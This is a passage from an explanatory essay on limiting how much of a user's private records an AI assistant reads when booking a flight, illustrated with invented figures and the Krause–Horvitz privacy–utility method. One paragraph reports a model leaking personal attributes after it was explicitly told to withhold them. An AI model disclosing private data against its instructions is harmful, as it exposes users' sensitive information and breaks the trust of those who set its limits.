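Suppose 20% of people who collect a child at 17:00 on Thursdays have a weekly busy block at that time, and so do 10% of everyone else. The block then has a likelihood ratio of 2, compared with 20 for the word. With the earlier prior odds of 1 to 9, the probability that Lena is collecting a child rises to only 18%, instead of 69%. The resulting expected losses are below, using the earlier figures of 1,000 dollars for a missed pickup, 37 for the more expensive flight and 2 for a question.

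| What the assistant sees | Probability of a pickup | Buy the 16:40 | Buy the 19:30 | Ask Lena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A busy block | 18% | 182 | 30 | 2 |
| The word "pickup" | 69% | 690 | 11 | 2 |

Asking is the best choice in both cases, so the word doesn't affect this decision. The assistant can write, "You have something at 17:00 on Thursday. Does it rule out the 16:40?" Lena can check her own calendar to see what it is, and she reveals nothing about a child unless she wants to.

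The free/busy view becomes less useful when Lena's week is full. She may have a dozen blocks, including the "project sync" that nobody attends, and the assistant would have to ask about each one that overlaps a flight. The assistant also can't distinguish a school pickup, which requires her to be there, from a phone call she could take in Chicago after the 07:15 flight. Adding a location, or just a label such as "in person", would solve this without revealing the block's purpose.

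Per-task access limits what the assistant reads by time and subject. To book the flight, Lena might let it see her calendar for Thursday and Friday for the next ten minutes, and nothing from her bank. She could also let an assistant read email but not send it, as Muse's settings allow. OpenAI's proposals in a privacy hackathon report include narrower tool permissions, so that an agent can retrieve only the data a user is authorised to see. The drawback is that permissions take effort, and if Lena had to tick a list of boxes before every booking, she would soon approve everything.

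On-device processing keeps the records on Lena's phone and sends out only the result. This protects against the company reading the records, leaking them from its servers or finding new uses for them. Muse's planned encrypted version aims to give much the same protection in the cloud. Neither protects information the assistant puts in an email, such as a request for a refrigerator for medical supplies, because the recipient still reads it.

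Retrieving only the relevant events also helps limit disclosure. GPT-6.1-Sol leaked attributes after being explicitly told to keep them out, which suggests that withholding a record from a model is safer than telling the model to ignore it. Huang and colleagues propose filtering out sensitive memories that the task doesn't require before the assistant drafts its reply, and having a separate model rewrite the reply afterwards to remove revealing details. The second model would have to keep the details the task needs.

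### Weighing each record against its sensitivity

These methods leave open how much the assistant should read. Horvitz, who designed LookOut, worked on this with Andreas Krause in *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services* (2010). Their example was web search, where knowing a person's location, age or past searches can improve the results. They score each possible set of data, A, by what it adds to the service minus what it costs in privacy:

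score(A) = benefit(A) − w × sensitivity(A)

The number w sets how heavily privacy counts. Krause and Horvitz measured the benefit of the data by how much it narrowed down what the searcher was looking for. Their measure of sensitivity included how much the data would help identify the person. They used a large survey to find out how willing people were to trade privacy for better results.

Trying every possible set would take far too long, so their method builds a good one step by step. It relies on two tendencies. Each new piece of data usually adds less benefit than it would have alone, because it overlaps with what the service already knows. It also usually adds more privacy cost than it would have alone, because combinations identify people much better than single facts do, as the card study showed.

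Here is how such a method might choose records for Lena's flight. The figures are invented, in dollars, with w set to 1.

| Record added next | Extra benefit | Extra privacy cost | Change in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Busy blocks on Thursday and Friday | 20 | 1 | +19 |
| Titles of those entries | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| Emails that mention those days | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| A year of card payments | 0.5 | 12 | −11.5 |

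The assistant would read the first two and stop. If both tendencies hold, the emails won't become worth reading later, because their benefit can only shrink and their privacy cost can only grow as the assistant reads more.

Krause and Horvitz used search logs from volunteers to show that a service could achieve significant personalization with relatively little information about each user. This fits the more recent finding that an agent's performance levelled off after a few dozen relevant events. Both results suggest that an assistant rarely needs to read all of a user's records just to learn their tastes.

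Constraints are a harder case because the first tendency can fail. In the earlier example of the exam at 19:00, it took three facts together to rule out the plan. Each would seem almost worthless on its own, so a method that adds one record at a time might stop before it reached the second. The assistant could reduce this problem by treating everything about one day as a single item and deciding whether to read all of it or none.

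The time it takes Lena to answer a question also limits what a record is worth. If she can settle the matter with 2 dollars' worth of her time, reading her email to avoid asking saves at most 2 dollars. Records are worth much more than that only when the assistant finds a problem in them that it wouldn't have known to ask about, or when Lena can't answer in time.

### Choosing before reading

One objection to limiting what an assistant reads is that it can't know which record matters until it has read it. "Pickup" looks unimportant, but an assistant that skipped it to protect Lena's privacy would put her on the wrong flight.

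The objection is right about individual records but weaker about kinds of record. Krause and Horvitz's method needs only the expected benefit of a type of data, which a service can estimate from people who have volunteered their data. Without opening Lena's records, an assistant can know that calendar entries on the day of travel often rule out flights and that grocery receipts almost never do. It can also read in stages. For example, it could start with the busy blocks, open the title of any block that overlaps a cheap flight, and look at emails only if the title is unclear and Lena doesn't reply.

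But an average can hide rare records that matter a lot. Most of Lena's old emails are irrelevant to booking a flight, yet one might contain a court date. Narrow retrieval is more likely to miss such records, because the decisive evidence is often scattered and seldom resembles the request. Lena might accept wider reading for a flight but not for a haircut, which is a reason to let her set the limit by type of task.

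Another option is to separate the part of the assistant that reads from the part that acts. A program on Lena's phone could search all her records and pass on a single line, "must be in her home city until 17:30 on Thursday". The part that deals with airlines and clients would then have no information about a child, school or clinic to disclose. Lena would still lose some privacy, because the program reads everything, and every booking would depend on the program interpreting her records correctly. A mistake in the line would also be hard to spot without the record behind it. The program should therefore show that record to Lena, who already knows what is in her calendar, and keep it from everyone else.
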